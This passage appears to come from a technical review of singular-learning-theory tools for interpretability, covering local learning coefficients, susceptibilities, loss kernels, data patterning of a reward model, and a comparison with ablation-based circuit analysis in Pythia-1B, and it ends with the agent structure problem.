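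The sampler's settings may also have made the LLC estimate mostly a measure of curvature. Wang and Murfet used nβ = 100 and a localisation strength of γ = 500. Because the localisation is so strong, a direction of curvature h adds only about h/10 to the estimate when h is well below 5, instead of the full 1/2. If most directions are that flat, the estimate is roughly a tenth of the total curvature and contains little information about the exponent λ. The result would then support the curvature view as much as structural Bayesianism. Reselecting the sequences by their effect on total curvature and retraining would show whether the LLC estimate adds anything beyond total curvature.

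## Locating structure in language models by how the posterior responds to data

In the bracket experiment, Wang and Murfet estimated how the LLC of a whole network would respond to each training sequence. Researchers have made similar estimates for single attention heads to find out which parts of a language model deal with which kinds of text. If structural Bayesianism is right, their findings should agree with those from other methods applied to the same models.

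Locating structure requires a number for each part of a network instead of one for the whole. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues introduced such a number, the refined LLC, in 2024, and Baker, Wang and colleagues built on it in *Structural Inference* (2025). The LLC can be refined by weights or by data. In the first case, the sampler varies only the weights of one component C, such as a head, and keeps all other weights at their trained values. In the second, the loss on a particular kind of text, such as code, replaces the training loss in the usual estimate. This makes it possible to compare how tightly code and legal text constrain the same head. But the LLC requires a minimum of the loss, and a network trained on a mixture of texts may not be at a minimum of the loss on code alone. Baker and colleagues therefore ask what happens when the share of code in the training mixture rises very slightly.

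### Susceptibility

Let q be the distribution of the training data and q′ the distribution of the code. For small h, the mixture q_h = (1 − h)q + hq′ contains slightly more code than q. The observable, meaning the quantity to track, is the rise in loss when only the weights of C move:

φ(w) = L(w) − L(w*), with all weights outside C at their trained values.

The susceptibility of C to code is the rate at which the posterior average of φ changes as h increases from zero, divided by nβ:

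χ = (1/nβ) · d⟨φ⟩/dh.

This seems to require a new posterior for every mixture, but samples from the original one are enough. Let ΔL(w) be the loss on code minus the loss on the training data. Adding a share h of code multiplies the posterior density at w by exp(−nβh·ΔL(w)), which is about 1 − nβh·ΔL(w), before one rescales the total to 1. Weights that do comparatively badly on code lose mass to weights that do well on it. The average of φ therefore falls if φ tends to be high where ΔL is high, and the derivative is

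χ = −Cov(φ, ΔL).

A sampler can estimate this covariance by recording both losses at every step.

Suppose a network has two heads with one weight each, a and b, which are both zero after training. The loss is a² on prose and b² on code, and the training data contain equal amounts of the two, so L = ½a² + ½b². With nβ = 10, a and b are independent Gaussians with variance 0.1. For a shift towards prose, ΔL = ½a² − ½b². Head A has φ = ½a², whose covariance with ΔL is a quarter of the variance of a², or 0.005. The four susceptibilities are:

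| | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|
| **More prose** | −0.005 | 0.005 |
| **More code** | 0.005 | −0.005 |

More prose in the data keeps a closer to zero and lets b vary more.

Baker and colleagues interpret a negative value as *expression*, where the head helps to predict the text, and a positive value as *suppression*, where it works against the prediction. The example casts doubt on the second interpretation. Head B has no effect on prose, yet its susceptibility to prose is positive because susceptibilities average to zero over the training data. The argument for suppression concerns a covariance without this centring, but Baker and colleagues subtract each head's average before analysing the values. A positive value may therefore mean only that a head is less involved than usual.

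The shift can also be towards a single token y after a context x, and ΔL is then the loss on that token minus L. The susceptibility to a larger body of text is the average of these per-token values. Baker and colleagues checked this by measuring the response to mixtures with 10 per cent new text, which should be a tenth of the per-token average. The two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.96 and a ratio of 9.8, compared with the predicted 10.

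### The response matrix and the induction circuit

The response matrix has a row for each token or type of text and a column for each component. A singular value decomposition of this matrix pairs patterns across the data with patterns across the components. One pair is enough to describe the table above. This pair links the contrast between prose and code with the contrast between B and A, but it doesn't show whether A handles prose, B handles code, or both.

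Baker and colleagues applied this to a language model with 3 million parameters and two layers, each with eight attention heads. Hoogland and colleagues had studied the training stages of this kind of model. Baker and colleagues sampled 20,000 tokens from each of their datasets, which included code, patents, legal opinions and emails, and applied PCA to the susceptibilities of each layer.

The second principal component separated the heads of the induction circuit from the others. Its weights were positive on all five heads that the 2024 work on the refined LLC had assigned to this circuit, three in the first layer and two in the second, and negative on the other eleven. In the data, it contrasted word endings with induction patterns, where an uncommon pair of tokens appears again in the same text. The same grouping appeared in all four training runs. If every division of a layer's eight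 heads into two groups were equally likely, the chance of getting both layers right would be about one in 16,000. Some divisions are no doubt more likely than others, but coincidence is still not a good explanation.

The earlier identification is not fully independent, since the teams overlap and the refined LLC comes from the same kind of sampling. But the earlier work also used ablation, which means switching off a head and measuring the change in loss. Ablation had identified three heads that help to predict closing brackets, and all three are among the five heads with positive weights in the third component. Another of the five is active in phrases that resemble brackets in some ways. Baker and colleagues consider the third component a less clear match than the second.

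However, when they compared two heads on two datasets, they found almost no correlation across individual tokens between a head's susceptibility and the effect of ablating it. They take this as evidence that susceptibilities contain information that ablation does not. It also shows that expression cannot simply mean that removing the head would make the token harder to predict. Susceptibilities match known circuits at the level of groups of heads, but the meaning of a single value for a single token is much less certain.

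The first principal component is nearly the same for all heads and accounts for 95 per cent of the variance in the first layer and 99 per cent in the second. It is positive for word endings, induction patterns and closing brackets, and negative for word beginnings and spaces. Baker and colleagues suggest that it reflects the model's ability to divide text into words.

Part of it may instead come from the estimator. The covariance requires the average of φ times the average of ΔL. Baker and colleagues take the first average over samples in which only C varies, and the second over samples in which all the weights vary. For a given token, this adds a term that is the same for every head apart from a scale factor. Suppose the loss on prose in the example above also included the squares of 98 further weights. The estimator would then give about 0.24 for head A and 0.25 for head B on prose, and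 the negatives of these values on code, although A still matters only for prose and B only for code. The first component may therefore mostly measure how much noise anywhere in the network worsens a token's prediction. Word endings and closing brackets are usually easy to predict from the context, so noise can worsen their predictions more. The second component accounts for about 40 per cent of the remaining variance in the first layer and 45 per cent in the second, so the circuit is not just noise, even though its share of the total variance is small.

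As in the bracket experiment, the localisation is strong. With nβ = 30 and γ = 300, it outweighs the loss in directions where the curvature is below 10, and in much flatter directions the samples are close to Gaussian noise. The induction circuit can therefore be detected from how losses vary together under small changes to the weights, but this experiment does not show that finding it requires the detailed shape of the posterior. Baker and colleagues call the quality of the sampling their main limitation and say that it is poorly understood how the sampling settings affect susceptibilities.

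In *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025), Wang, Baker and colleagues followed the same small model through training. According to *Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026), the earlier work found that average susceptibilities to patterns such as induction and brackets start small and then grow quickly as the model develops. This growth would be expected if susceptibilities depend on learned structure, since the text doesn't change during training.

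### Clusters of tokens

Gordon and colleagues switched to Pythia-14M, a model with 14 million parameters, and looked for groups of tokens instead of groups of heads. They sampled 60,000 tokens in context from each of 13 datasets, 780,000 in all. For each token, they computed a susceptibility for every attention head, which made the token a point in a space with one dimension per head. They removed the part of the response that all heads share, which corresponds to the first principal component of the earlier study.

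They use Chen and Murfet's modes, the patterns that link contexts to continuations, to explain why clusters should form in this space. In their formula, a token's susceptibilities are a weighted sum of the model's responses to the modes, minus a constant. The weights depend only on the text, and the responses depend only on the model. Two tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons have similar weights, so they are close together. Tokens can also be close because the model doesn't respond to the mode that distinguishes them. Nobody can compute the full set of modes for natural language, so the link between a given cluster and a mode remains a hypothesis.

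Gordon and colleagues found clusters by connecting each point to its nearest neighbours and searching for groups with low *conductance*, which is roughly the share of a group's connections that lead out of it. The first searches mostly returned parts of one large central mass, so they removed each group after examining it and searched again. This produced 510 clusters. One contains thousands of prepositions, and another contains the dashes that separate clauses. Others contain the months and seasons, or the exponent 2 in mathematical expressions.

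To check whether the clusters reflect more than the identity of the token, Gordon and colleagues looked for the same token in different clusters and for different tokens in the same one. An asterisk falls into one set of clusters when it means multiplication and into another when it marks emphasis. Opening and closing quotation marks also fall into different clusters. Conversely, the letters h, u, y, o and w share a cluster when they are variables after a multiplication sign. The susceptibilities therefore depend on context. Gordon and colleagues also conclude that two uses of an opening bracket involve distinct computational mechanisms, but their evidence is the distance between the clusters. Confirming the conclusion would require an intervention that changes one use of the bracket and leaves the other alone.

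The researchers offer three kinds of outside support. First, they had a language model describe the clusters and then checked its descriptions. In most of a random sample of 30 clusters, a single theme described more than 90 per cent of the tokens. This shows that people can recognise the groups, but they can also recognise many groupings that have nothing to do with a model's internal parts.

Second, they compared the clusters with the features of sparse autoencoders, which describe each of a network's activations with a small number of active features. Of the 510 clusters, 259 (50.8 per cent) matched a feature that was unusually active on the cluster's tokens and mostly inactive on those of other clusters. This evidence comes from a different method, based on activations instead of weights. But the features came from a larger model, Pythia-70M, and a feature that responds to a single token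 would match any cluster made up of that token. Gordon and colleagues also warn against reading too much into the match rate, because several features usually describe a token, while each token belongs to at most one cluster.

Third, they took the clusters from Pythia-14M and measured their conductance using susceptibilities from models of 31 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The conductance was well below 1 in every model, whereas random groups of tokens had a conductance of about 1. The clusters are therefore not peculiar to one small network. But random groups are a weak comparison, because groups that share a token or a dataset might have low conductance in any model. A harder test would compare the clusters with groups of equal size that share a token but mix its uses.

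When Gordon and colleagues searched the larger models directly, they found fewer clusters, between 241 and 358, although one would expect a larger model to recognise more patterns. They suggest that sampling becomes harder with more parameters, that distances become noisier with more heads, and that clusters are more diffuse in a model that responds to more patterns. Cost is less of an obstacle. Baker and colleagues put the cost of one checkpoint, with all 384 heads, at about $2,000 for Pythia-410M and $5,000 for Pythia-1.4B.

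### Comparing inputs by their losses

A simpler method leaves out the components and asks whether two inputs depend on the same weights. Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025), in *The Loss Kernel*, define

K(z, z′) = Cov(ℓ(z; w), ℓ(z′; w)),

where ℓ(z; w) is the loss on input z and the weights w come from a local posterior. If the same changes in the weights harm both inputs, the covariance is positive. If the loss is a sum of two parts that use separate weights, inputs that depend on different parts should have a covariance of zero. In the two-head example, this is the covariance of a² and b².

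Adam and colleagues tested this prediction on a two-layer transformer that had learned both addition and division modulo 97. Across 10,000 inputs, the covariances between an addition and a division were close to zero, while those between two inputs from the same task were much larger. A map of the inputs showed one cluster for each task and a small third cluster for divisions of zero. In a related analysis of how each input's loss rose under the perturbations, a random input from one task ranked above a random input from the other along a single axis 93 per cent of the time.

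The result agrees with the theory, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Adam and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know whether the network computes the two operations with separate mechanisms. They also gave each operation its own input vocabulary to encourage separation. The weights that encode the input symbols therefore differ between the tasks, which alone could lower the covariance even if the tasks shared everything after this first step. Using a common vocabulary with one extra symbol to specify the operation would reduce this problem.

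They then applied the method to the image classifier Inception-v1, using 10,000 images from ImageNet. Animals separated from objects, and within the animals there were regions for dogs, birds and insects. The arrangement resembled WordNet, the hierarchy of word meanings from which ImageNet takes its labels. There was no coherent structure at the start of training, and broad groups appeared before fine ones, so the arrangement was a product of training. However, WordNet is a standard for what the labels mean, not for how the classifier works internally. Some images were also close to one another because of colour, texture or layout, and WordNet cannot be used to check those similarities.

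### Choosing data to produce a structure

Patterning provides a stronger test. One predicts from the susceptibilities what different training data would do, and then trains on those data. If χ is a response matrix with a row for each observable and a column for each kind of data, a small change dh in the data changes the posterior averages μ by

dμ = χ · dh,

up to a constant factor. To obtain a desired change dμ, one solves for the data:

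dh = χ⁺ · dμ,

where χ⁺ is the pseudoinverse, which gives the smallest change in the data that achieves the target or comes as close as possible. In the two-head example, adding prose and removing code lowers the average for A and raises it for B. No change in the mixture can lower both to first order, because the two susceptibilities to prose are equal and opposite. The pseudoinverse also divides each pattern by its singular value. Weak patterns, which sampling errors affect most, therefore receive the largest corrections.

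If the target is the induction circuit, as represented by the second principal component, the solution is to reweight the tokens by their values in the matching data pattern. Wang and Murfet did this for the 3-million-parameter model. Upweighting the tokens on the induction side made the circuit form sooner, and downweighting them delayed or prevented it. In smaller checks, they also stunted a structure associated with spacing tokens and grew a similar one for brackets and other delimiters.

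This experiment provides causal evidence that the data pattern and the circuit are linked, which the decomposition alone could not provide. But anyone who knows what induction heads do would expect them to form sooner on text with more repeated sequences, so the experiment confirms the link more than it shows that finding it requires a posterior.

In *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026) made a less obvious prediction and compared it with simpler methods. They trained a transformer with 15 million parameters to generate 16×16 grids in which a connected path of occupied squares runs from bottom to top. The density of occupied squares varied between grids. Most squares have little to do with the path, so they isolated the part of the susceptibility that comes from critical squares, which must be occupied for a path to exist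 given the squares the model has already seen.

This part was positive at every density and larger at low densities, so they inferred that sparse grids make it easier to learn about paths. When they retrained the model on data with more sparse grids or more dense ones, it learned to produce long connected clusters faster on the sparse data. The loss and the size of its gradient did not predict this as cleanly. A third alternative, comparing the gradient's direction with its direction at critical squares, showed some of the same structure, so the advantage over ordinary gradients is modest. The result also makes intuitive sense, because when a sparse grid contains a path, the path makes up a larger share of the occupied squares.

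In their second experiment, Hitchcock and colleagues restricted the observable to one component of a transformer that had learned to predict the motion of colliding particles. They measured the model's susceptibility to a shift towards states with stronger collision forces. When only the attention heads could vary, the susceptibility changed from positive to negative at about the time the model's errors on colliding particles fell sharply. When all the weights could vary, it stayed flat. The collision error is independent evidence of when the change happened, but it does not show that the heads were responsible. Only the heads can pass information between particles in this architecture, so they were already the natural candidates. The researchers did not systematically study how the results depend on the sampler's settings.

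### A reward model with 9 billion parameters

The largest application is to reward models, which score a language model's answers to guide its training. Developers train reward models on pairs of answers, one chosen and one rejected. These models tend to prefer long, richly formatted answers, partly because the chosen answer is often the longer one. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) tried to weaken this bias in a model based on Gemma 2 9B by reweighting its 74,508 training pairs.

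Their observables were losses on RM-Bench, a test with three levels of difficulty. In easy pairs, the better answer is also longer or more heavily formatted. In normal pairs, the styles match, and in hard pairs the worse answer has the more elaborate style. The first target was to raise the loss on easy pairs and lower it on the others, most of all on hard pairs. The second set separate targets for each level in five subject areas. After retraining, the average accuracies over five runs, in per cent, were:

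| | Original data | 3 targets | 15 targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 87.6 | 73.6 | 82.0 |
| Normal | 70.6 | 69.1 | 71.2 |
| Hard | 42.4 | 56.6 | 52.6 |
| RewardBench 2 | 77.4 | 76.0 | 73.1 |

With three targets, the model gained 14.2 points on hard pairs and lost almost exactly as many on easy ones. A weaker preference for long answers should have this effect, and results on the normal pairs indicate that the model did not become better at judging content. Wang and colleagues used RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 to help choose the targets and the reweighting strength, so neither benchmark is a fully independent test.

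The method failed on harmless requests that the model should answer instead of refusing, where accuracy on easy pairs fell by 44.1 points. In 2,112 training pairs, the rejected answer was a refusal and the chosen answer was at least twice as long. These pairs had an average weight of 0.27, compared with 0.97 overall. Resetting their weights to 1 and retraining shrank the drop to 13.3 points and preserved the gain on hard pairs. This is good evidence that the weights identify which training pairs cause which behaviour. A control that weighted pairs only by the difference in length did much worse, so length differences alone don't explain the method's results.

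Without new sampling, the same weights also raised accuracy on hard pairs in other models, by 16.0 points in Gemma 2 2B and 13.6 in Gemma 2 27B, but by only 2.8 in Llama 3.1 8B. Within the Gemma family, the weights therefore capture something about the data that does not depend on the details of one network's posterior. The weak transfer to Llama suggests that what they capture is not a property of the data alone.

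The theory holds only for small changes, and these were larger. About 5 per cent of the weights in the first experiment were negative, and Wang and colleagues handled these by swapping the chosen and rejected answers. They say that the theory supplies a direction and that its usefulness for changes this large is an empirical finding. Estimating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on B200 processors. Because the observables were losses on a benchmark rather than on components of the network, the experiment shows which training pairs strengthen the preference for long answers but not which parts of the network produce it.

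## Do the geometric measures agree with circuits found by intervention?

Researchers establish a circuit by intervention, changing part of a network while it runs and recording the effect on the output. The result does not depend on a posterior, so it can serve as a check on geometric measures. Baker and colleagues found that susceptibilities grouped the attention heads of a small language model much as ablation had, but they found no such agreement for individual tokens. They also found no simple relation between susceptibilities and neurons' direct effects on the score of an output. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) report what they call the first test of whether the two approaches agree in a pretrained language model.

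### What an ablation can show

Ablation replaces a component's output with zero or with its average over many inputs. If the predictions change, the network depended on that output. An attention layer ends with a matrix that mixes the outputs of its heads, so a head has to be ablated before this step. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compares ablation before and after the mixing on a copying task in GPT-2 small. The two sets of effects had a correlation of 0.057, and their top five heads did not overlap. When heads were ablated before the mixing, ablating five heads chosen on one part of the data had a larger effect on the rest of the data than ablating random heads, including random heads from the same layers. But the effect was not reliably specific to copying.

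If several components do the same job, removing one may change little because the others compensate. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports ablations of whole groups of heads involved in induction. In four models, the separate effects of removing the five main induction heads and removing the rest of their group added up to much more than the effect of removing the whole group at once. In Pythia-2.8B, the group contained 443 of the 1,024 heads, so the same layers didn't have enough other heads for a proper control.

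Ablation effects also change during training. According to *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026), many of the heads with the largest ablation effects at early Pythia checkpoints behave as attention sinks, with every position attending to the first token. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) follows heads in Pythia models that learn to attend to words that resolve an ambiguity. By the end of training, removing these heads had no more effect than removing comparison heads. The size of an ablation effect therefore does not show what a component does, and a component with a small effect may still be relevant.

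### A bracket circuit in Pythia-1B

Each Pythia model comes with 154 checkpoints, and *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) had already traced circuits for other tasks through all of them. Ji and colleagues chose Pythia-1B, which has 16 layers, each with eight attention heads and one MLP (a block of ordinary hidden units), for a total of 144 components. The model reads nested brackets of two or four types and must predict the next closing bracket. A known algorithm does this with a stack, a list of the brackets that are still open. An opening bracket adds an entry to the end, a closing bracket removes the last entry, and the next closing bracket must match whichever entry is last.

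Pythia-1B has learned this only partly. With four types of bracket, its top prediction was correct at 59.5 per cent of the positions where a closing bracket came next. Most of its errors were opening brackets, which are usually legal there too. Among the four closing brackets alone, it ranked the correct one first 86 per cent of the time.

Ji and colleagues ablated every component, then restored components to an ablated model one by one until it recovered 80 per cent of its original score. After further tests of what each candidate reads and writes, they assigned 26 components to five stages:

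| Stage | Components |
|---|---|
| Encode the current bracket | All eight heads and the MLP of the first layer |
| Update the stack | The next five MLPs and three early heads |
| Read which type must close | Five heads in later layers |
| Turn the type into a closing bracket | One MLP |
| Shape the final prediction | The last three MLPs |

To validate the second stage, the researchers used one set of strings to find the directions in the activations that represent the stack, then removed those directions on new strings. Accuracy fell from 61.4 to 14.8 per cent, whereas removing the same number of random directions left it between 58.4 and 62.6 per cent. When they kept only the directions for the variables they had identified, the model retained 76 per cent of its score, so the description is good but incomplete. Some components push predictions away from the correct answer, and removing the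 answer directions from any one of the last three MLPs raised accuracy by 2.5 to 2.8 points. For the comparison with geometry, the researchers therefore measured each component's causal effect as the KL divergence between the predictions with and without it, which counts both harmful and helpful changes.

### Why geometry and interventions should agree

Changing a head's weights affects the rest of the network only through the head's output. Adding the resulting change directly to the output, with the original weights in place, gives exactly the same predictions. A small change to the weights is therefore also an intervention, and both geometric and intervention-based measurements depend on the map from a component's parameters to the model's predictions.

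Let u be a change in the component's weights, and let G(u) list the resulting changes in log-odds (logarithms of ratios between output probabilities) for every input. The rank of the matrix of first derivatives of G is the number of independent ways in which small changes in the weights can alter the outputs. The study's Proposition 1 states that if this rank has the same value ϱ everywhere near the trained weights, then

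λ = ϱ/2.

The proof shows that, near the trained weights, the KL divergence K(u) lies between two fixed multiples of the squared length of G(u). Because G has constant rank, we can choose coordinates in which G is (s₁, …, s_ϱ, 0, …, 0). K therefore grows like s₁² + … + s_ϱ², and each square contributes 1/2 to λ.

Where the rank is constant, curvature is enough to determine λ, so the two views can disagree about λ only where the rank changes. For K = (y + x²)², the rank is 1 everywhere and λ is 1/2. If y is held at zero, as when one studies a single component, K becomes x⁴. The rank is then 0 at the origin and 1 everywhere else, and λ is 1/4.

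Even an exact λ may not reflect the size of a component's causal effect. Suppose a component outputs sθ, the noise has variance 1, and the trained value of θ is 1. Then K = ½s²(θ − 1)², so λ is 1/2 for every positive s. But ablating the component by setting θ to zero increases K by ½s². Both this increase and the curvature of K are proportional to s².

### How far the usual sampler moves the weights

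Ji and colleagues argue that standard estimates of the LLC do not describe the neighbourhood of the trained weights at this scale. They ran SGLD on five components and on the whole model at four checkpoints, with settings from a widely used software library (γ = 100, nβ = 636 or 1,700, and 160 steps). The chains ended at a typical distance from the trained weights of three to seven times the size of those weights, and none stayed where the predictions were preserved. With the smaller step size, the LLC estimate was negative in at least 21 of 24 cases, because the gradient was in effect training the model on brackets.

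The researchers' earlier settings, with much weaker localisation, moved the weights about as far. For the whole model at the last checkpoint, the loss on closing brackets rose from 1.38 to 10.56, close to the 10.83 that would result from guessing uniformly among the model's 50,304 tokens.

Much stronger localisation keeps the chain close, but then the loss has almost no influence on where it goes. Holding the weights to within about 5 per cent of their typical size requires γ ≈ 700,000. At nβ = 636, the loss constrains a direction as much as the pull does only if the curvature in that direction reaches about 1,100. The samples then come from the Gaussian prior, and the average rise in loss measures total curvature instead of λ, as may have happened in Wang and Murfet's bracket experiment.

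The criticism does not apply equally to all earlier work. The negative estimates arise partly because Pythia-1B is not at a minimum of the loss on brackets, which is less of a problem for the training loss. The tests also used the same step size for every weight, unlike the adaptive samplers that Hitchcock and Hoogland recommend. But smaller steps alone would not solve the problem, because with γ = 100 the samples eventually spread along a flat direction to a standard deviation of 0.1, about four times the size of a typical weight in this model (0.024).

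### Separating curvature from the rest

The remedy is to limit in advance how far the samples may move. A sample counts only if the KL divergence from the original predictions is at most 0.02, the loss changes by at most 0.1, accuracy changes by at most two percentage points and no weight matrix moves by more than half its typical size. Ji and colleagues draw random directions from a Gaussian of radius r, measured in units of typical weight size, and use each direction and its negative. They weight the samples by exp(−nβK) instead of running a Markov chain. K is measured relative to the checkpoint, so the checkpoint is an exact minimum of K.

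Opposite signs cancel the odd powers, so the average of K over the draws is

A·r² + B·r⁴ + smaller terms.

The Fisher part A is half the trace of the Fisher matrix, and the trace is the sum of the curvatures in all directions. The quartic part B measures the first departure from a parabola. For K = ½u² + cu⁴, A is ½ and B is 3c, so models with the same curvature can differ in B. Measuring the average at r and at r/2 separates A from B, because subtracting four times the value at r/2 from the value at r cancels the A term and leaves ¾Br⁴.

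Within the permitted region, the quartic part hardly affected the loss. At r = 0.025, the average loss was within 0.04 per cent of the value predicted from curvature alone. The researchers could therefore calculate the LLC estimate from the eigenvalues of the Fisher matrix. Each eigenvalue μ contributes ½ · sμ/(1 + sμ), where s = nβ/γ.

For small s, the sum is proportional to the Fisher trace. For large s, it counts each direction with curvature well above 1/s as 1/2, and should level off at λ. But it never levelled off, growing about fourfold with each tenfold increase in s between 10⁴ and 10⁶, and faster beyond that. The eigenvalues have no gap separating free directions from constrained ones, so there is no single number to report as a component's λ in Pythia-1B. The essay *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* makes the general objection that the theory's errors at finite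 data can be very large in models with so many dimensions.

### Which measures follow causal effects

At the last checkpoint, components with higher LLC estimates tended to have larger ablation effects (rank correlation 0.64). These estimates, made at s = 10, ranked the components almost exactly as the Fisher trace did (rank correlation 0.997), so they added almost no information beyond it.

For the comparison over training, Ji and colleagues asked whether each component's geometry and its ablation effect changed at the same times. They used partial rank correlations, which compare the order of the values after removing what the model's loss, the size of the weights and the training step already predict. The medians for changes between neighbouring checkpoints were:

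| Measure | Own ablation effect | Typical ablation effect in the model | Own effect, circuit components | Own effect, other components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Count at s = 10⁶ | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| Gain Fisher | 0.97 | 0.12 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Quartic part | −0.07 | – | 0.02 | −0.09 |

The correlation between a component's Fisher trace and its ablation effect was 0.51, and it was positive for 97 per cent of the components. But the trace followed the model's typical ablation effect almost as closely, and it still had a correlation of 0.26 with the ablation effect of another component chosen at random. Most of the agreement is therefore a trend across the whole model. A component's Fisher trace also depends on more than its own weights. When the researchers combined parts of different checkpoints, the component's own weights accounted for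 only 21 per cent of the changes in its trace, while later parts of the network accounted for 44 per cent and earlier parts for 35 per cent.

The gain Fisher is the curvature of K with respect to g when a component's output is multiplied by 1 + g. It is specific to the component, and after controlling for it, the Fisher trace has almost no association with ablation (0.07). But this result is nearly automatic, because setting g = −1 is the ablation itself. Ji and colleagues consider it an advantage that the gain Fisher doesn't require choosing a replacement for the component's output, but scaling the output down moves it towards zero, which effectively makes zero the replacement.

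The count is also specific to its component, but it barely tracked causal change inside the circuit. The researchers attribute this to how an established circuit component becomes more important: its effects grow along already constrained directions, as when s grows in the example with output sθ. If they are right, someone who monitored only the LLC during training could see a circuit form but miss its later growth.

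The quartic part did not correlate with ablation effects, but it did correlate with the SGLD estimates made with large movements of the weights (0.50). This suggests that such estimates partly measure how the loss behaves far from the trained network. Unlike any local measure, those estimates also rose as the model learned to represent the distance to the last unmatched bracket (0.46). However, this correlation is between overall levels and drops to 0.02 for changes between checkpoints, so two slow trends might explain it.

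### Groups and pairs of components

Removing heads one at a time can miss effects that appear when they are removed together. At step 32,000, removing all eight heads of the first layer lowered the score, here the gap between the correct closing bracket and a wrong one, by 2.80, while the effects of removing each head alone added up to only 0.08. By the end of training, the joint effect was 1.56 and the sum of the individual effects was 1.33. The sum of the heads' Fisher traces followed the sum of their individual effects (0.71) but not the joint effect (0.03).

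A small example shows how this can happen. Let the output be a + b − ab, with both parameters trained to 1. Setting either to zero leaves the output at 1, but setting both to zero reduces it to 0. With u = a − 1 and v = b − 1, the squared error is u²v². At the trained values, the curvature is zero in every direction. The learning coefficient λ is 0 for each parameter alone but 1/2 for the pair, so a joint learning coefficient would detect a backup that curvature and single ablations both miss. In Pythia-1B, the joint LLC estimate for the eight heads was 5.8 per cent below the sum of the separate estimates. A quadratic loss with coupled heads also produces a shortfall, so the shortfall does not by itself show that there is a backup.

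Ji and colleagues measured the *interaction curvature* of pairs of components, which is how much scaling one component's output changes the model's response to scaling the other's, excluding what either could do alone. They compared it with the effect of ablating both components minus the sum of the effects of ablating each, after removing what a model with linear responses would produce. Across 43 pairs from the circuit, the median partial correlations over training were 0.16, 0.14 and 0.16 on three new batches of strings, compared with about 0.05 for 43 control pairs. For changes between checkpoints, the correlations were below 0.1.

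The association is weak, but it held on new inputs and after the researchers controlled for the Fisher matrix. They also constructed a family of models that all have the same Fisher matrix and λ = 1, but in which the interaction between two components can have any strength, which changes the effect of removing both. In such cases, how the components work together depends on the higher-order shape of the loss and can't be determined from curvature or λ.

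### Curvature, structure and one bracket task

Small parameter changes are interventions, which is a concrete reason for structural Bayesianism to expect a link between posterior geometry and mechanism. The pairwise result also fits the strong form of structural Bayesianism, which relies on the full shape of the loss. But nearly all the agreement in Pythia-1B comes from second derivatives, which the curvature view already uses. The study does not show that the exponent λ, the singular part of the theory, helps locate a circuit.

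Curvature predicts the loss well but is less good at finding circuit components. Total curvature, the Fisher trace, does not distinguish the 26 circuit components from the other 118, and it follows the effect of ablation almost as closely in those 118 as in the circuit. The best measure, the gain Fisher, is curvature along a single direction, and one can compute it only after deciding what counts as a component. The curvature of single components is not enough to find redundant heads or interacting pairs.

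The small quartic share also depends on the region chosen, because quartic terms matter more further out. At r = 0.4, where samples from the MLPs left the permitted region, the LLC estimate for one MLP was up to 44 per cent above its quadratic value. A backup that takes over only when another component fails completely may have little effect on the loss inside a region where predictions barely change. Averaging over random directions in a head with two million parameters could also hide a few highly degenerate directions.

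The results may not carry over to other inputs. At the last checkpoint, the correlation was only 0.16 on closing brackets in natural text, compared with 0.64 before, and it was −0.18 among heads alone. The batch contained only 177 such brackets, and the researchers had not identified the circuit on natural text. Still, removing the stack directions lowered accuracy on these brackets from 83.6 to 58.2 per cent, so the model was using at least part of the circuit.

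The two correlations also depend on the choice of coordinates. They became 0.86 and 0.56 when the researchers gave every weight the same prior width, instead of one proportional to the typical size of the weights in its matrix. An exact λ would not change under such a rescaling. All 144 components also come from a single training run and share its trends, so they are not 144 independent tests. A second batch of bracket strings gave nearly the same associations, so the result is unlikely to be an accident of the inputs, but another training run might give a different result.

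## From policies to the structure of agents

The networks in the experiments on brackets and induction predict text, whereas an agent chooses actions. People who study an agent's internal structure want to know whether it has a goal, a model of its surroundings or a procedure that searches for plans, and its behaviour may not settle this. For example, suppose a mouse must reach a piece of cheese in an empty grid of 11 by 11 squares. One program could look up each move in a table with an entry for each of the 121 × 120 = 14,520 ways to place the mouse and the cheese. Another could compare their coordinates and step in any direction that brings the mouse closer. A third could simulate sequences of moves and choose the shortest one that ends at the cheese. All three can make identical moves from every starting position. But if someone builds a wall across the middle of the grid, the table has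 no entry for the new arrangement, the coordinate rule walks into the wall, and the search can find a way round if its simulation includes walls.

Altair (2024), in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, takes up Scott Garrabrant's question of whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. In 2022, John Wentworth had described a positive answer as a possible *selection theorem*, a proof that systems selected for one property must also have another. The web page *Agent structure problem* states the conjecture that a system that behaves like an agent probably has the structure of one, and calls it pre-formal.

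Altair says a system behaves like an agent if it steers events towards an outcome they would not otherwise have reached, and the narrower the target, the more agent-like the behaviour. Agent-like structure is harder to define. The *Agent-Structure Problem* entry on the discussion site LessWrong says it usually involves some search procedure. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* leaves open what "structure", "modular" and "planning module" could mean mathematically. According to a companion page, *Behavior versus structure*, the difference matters for safety because a system that behaves like an agent on some inputs may not do so on others, whereas a system with agent-like structure does so in general.

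### What behaviour can establish

Some selection theorems already let us infer from an agent's good performance that it has a world model. *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* describes a setting in which the world is a causal Bayesian network, a diagram of variables with arrows from causes to effects. One variable is the agent's decision and another is its utility. If the agent keeps its utility high no matter how we disturb the other variables, it must have learned how those variables affect utility.

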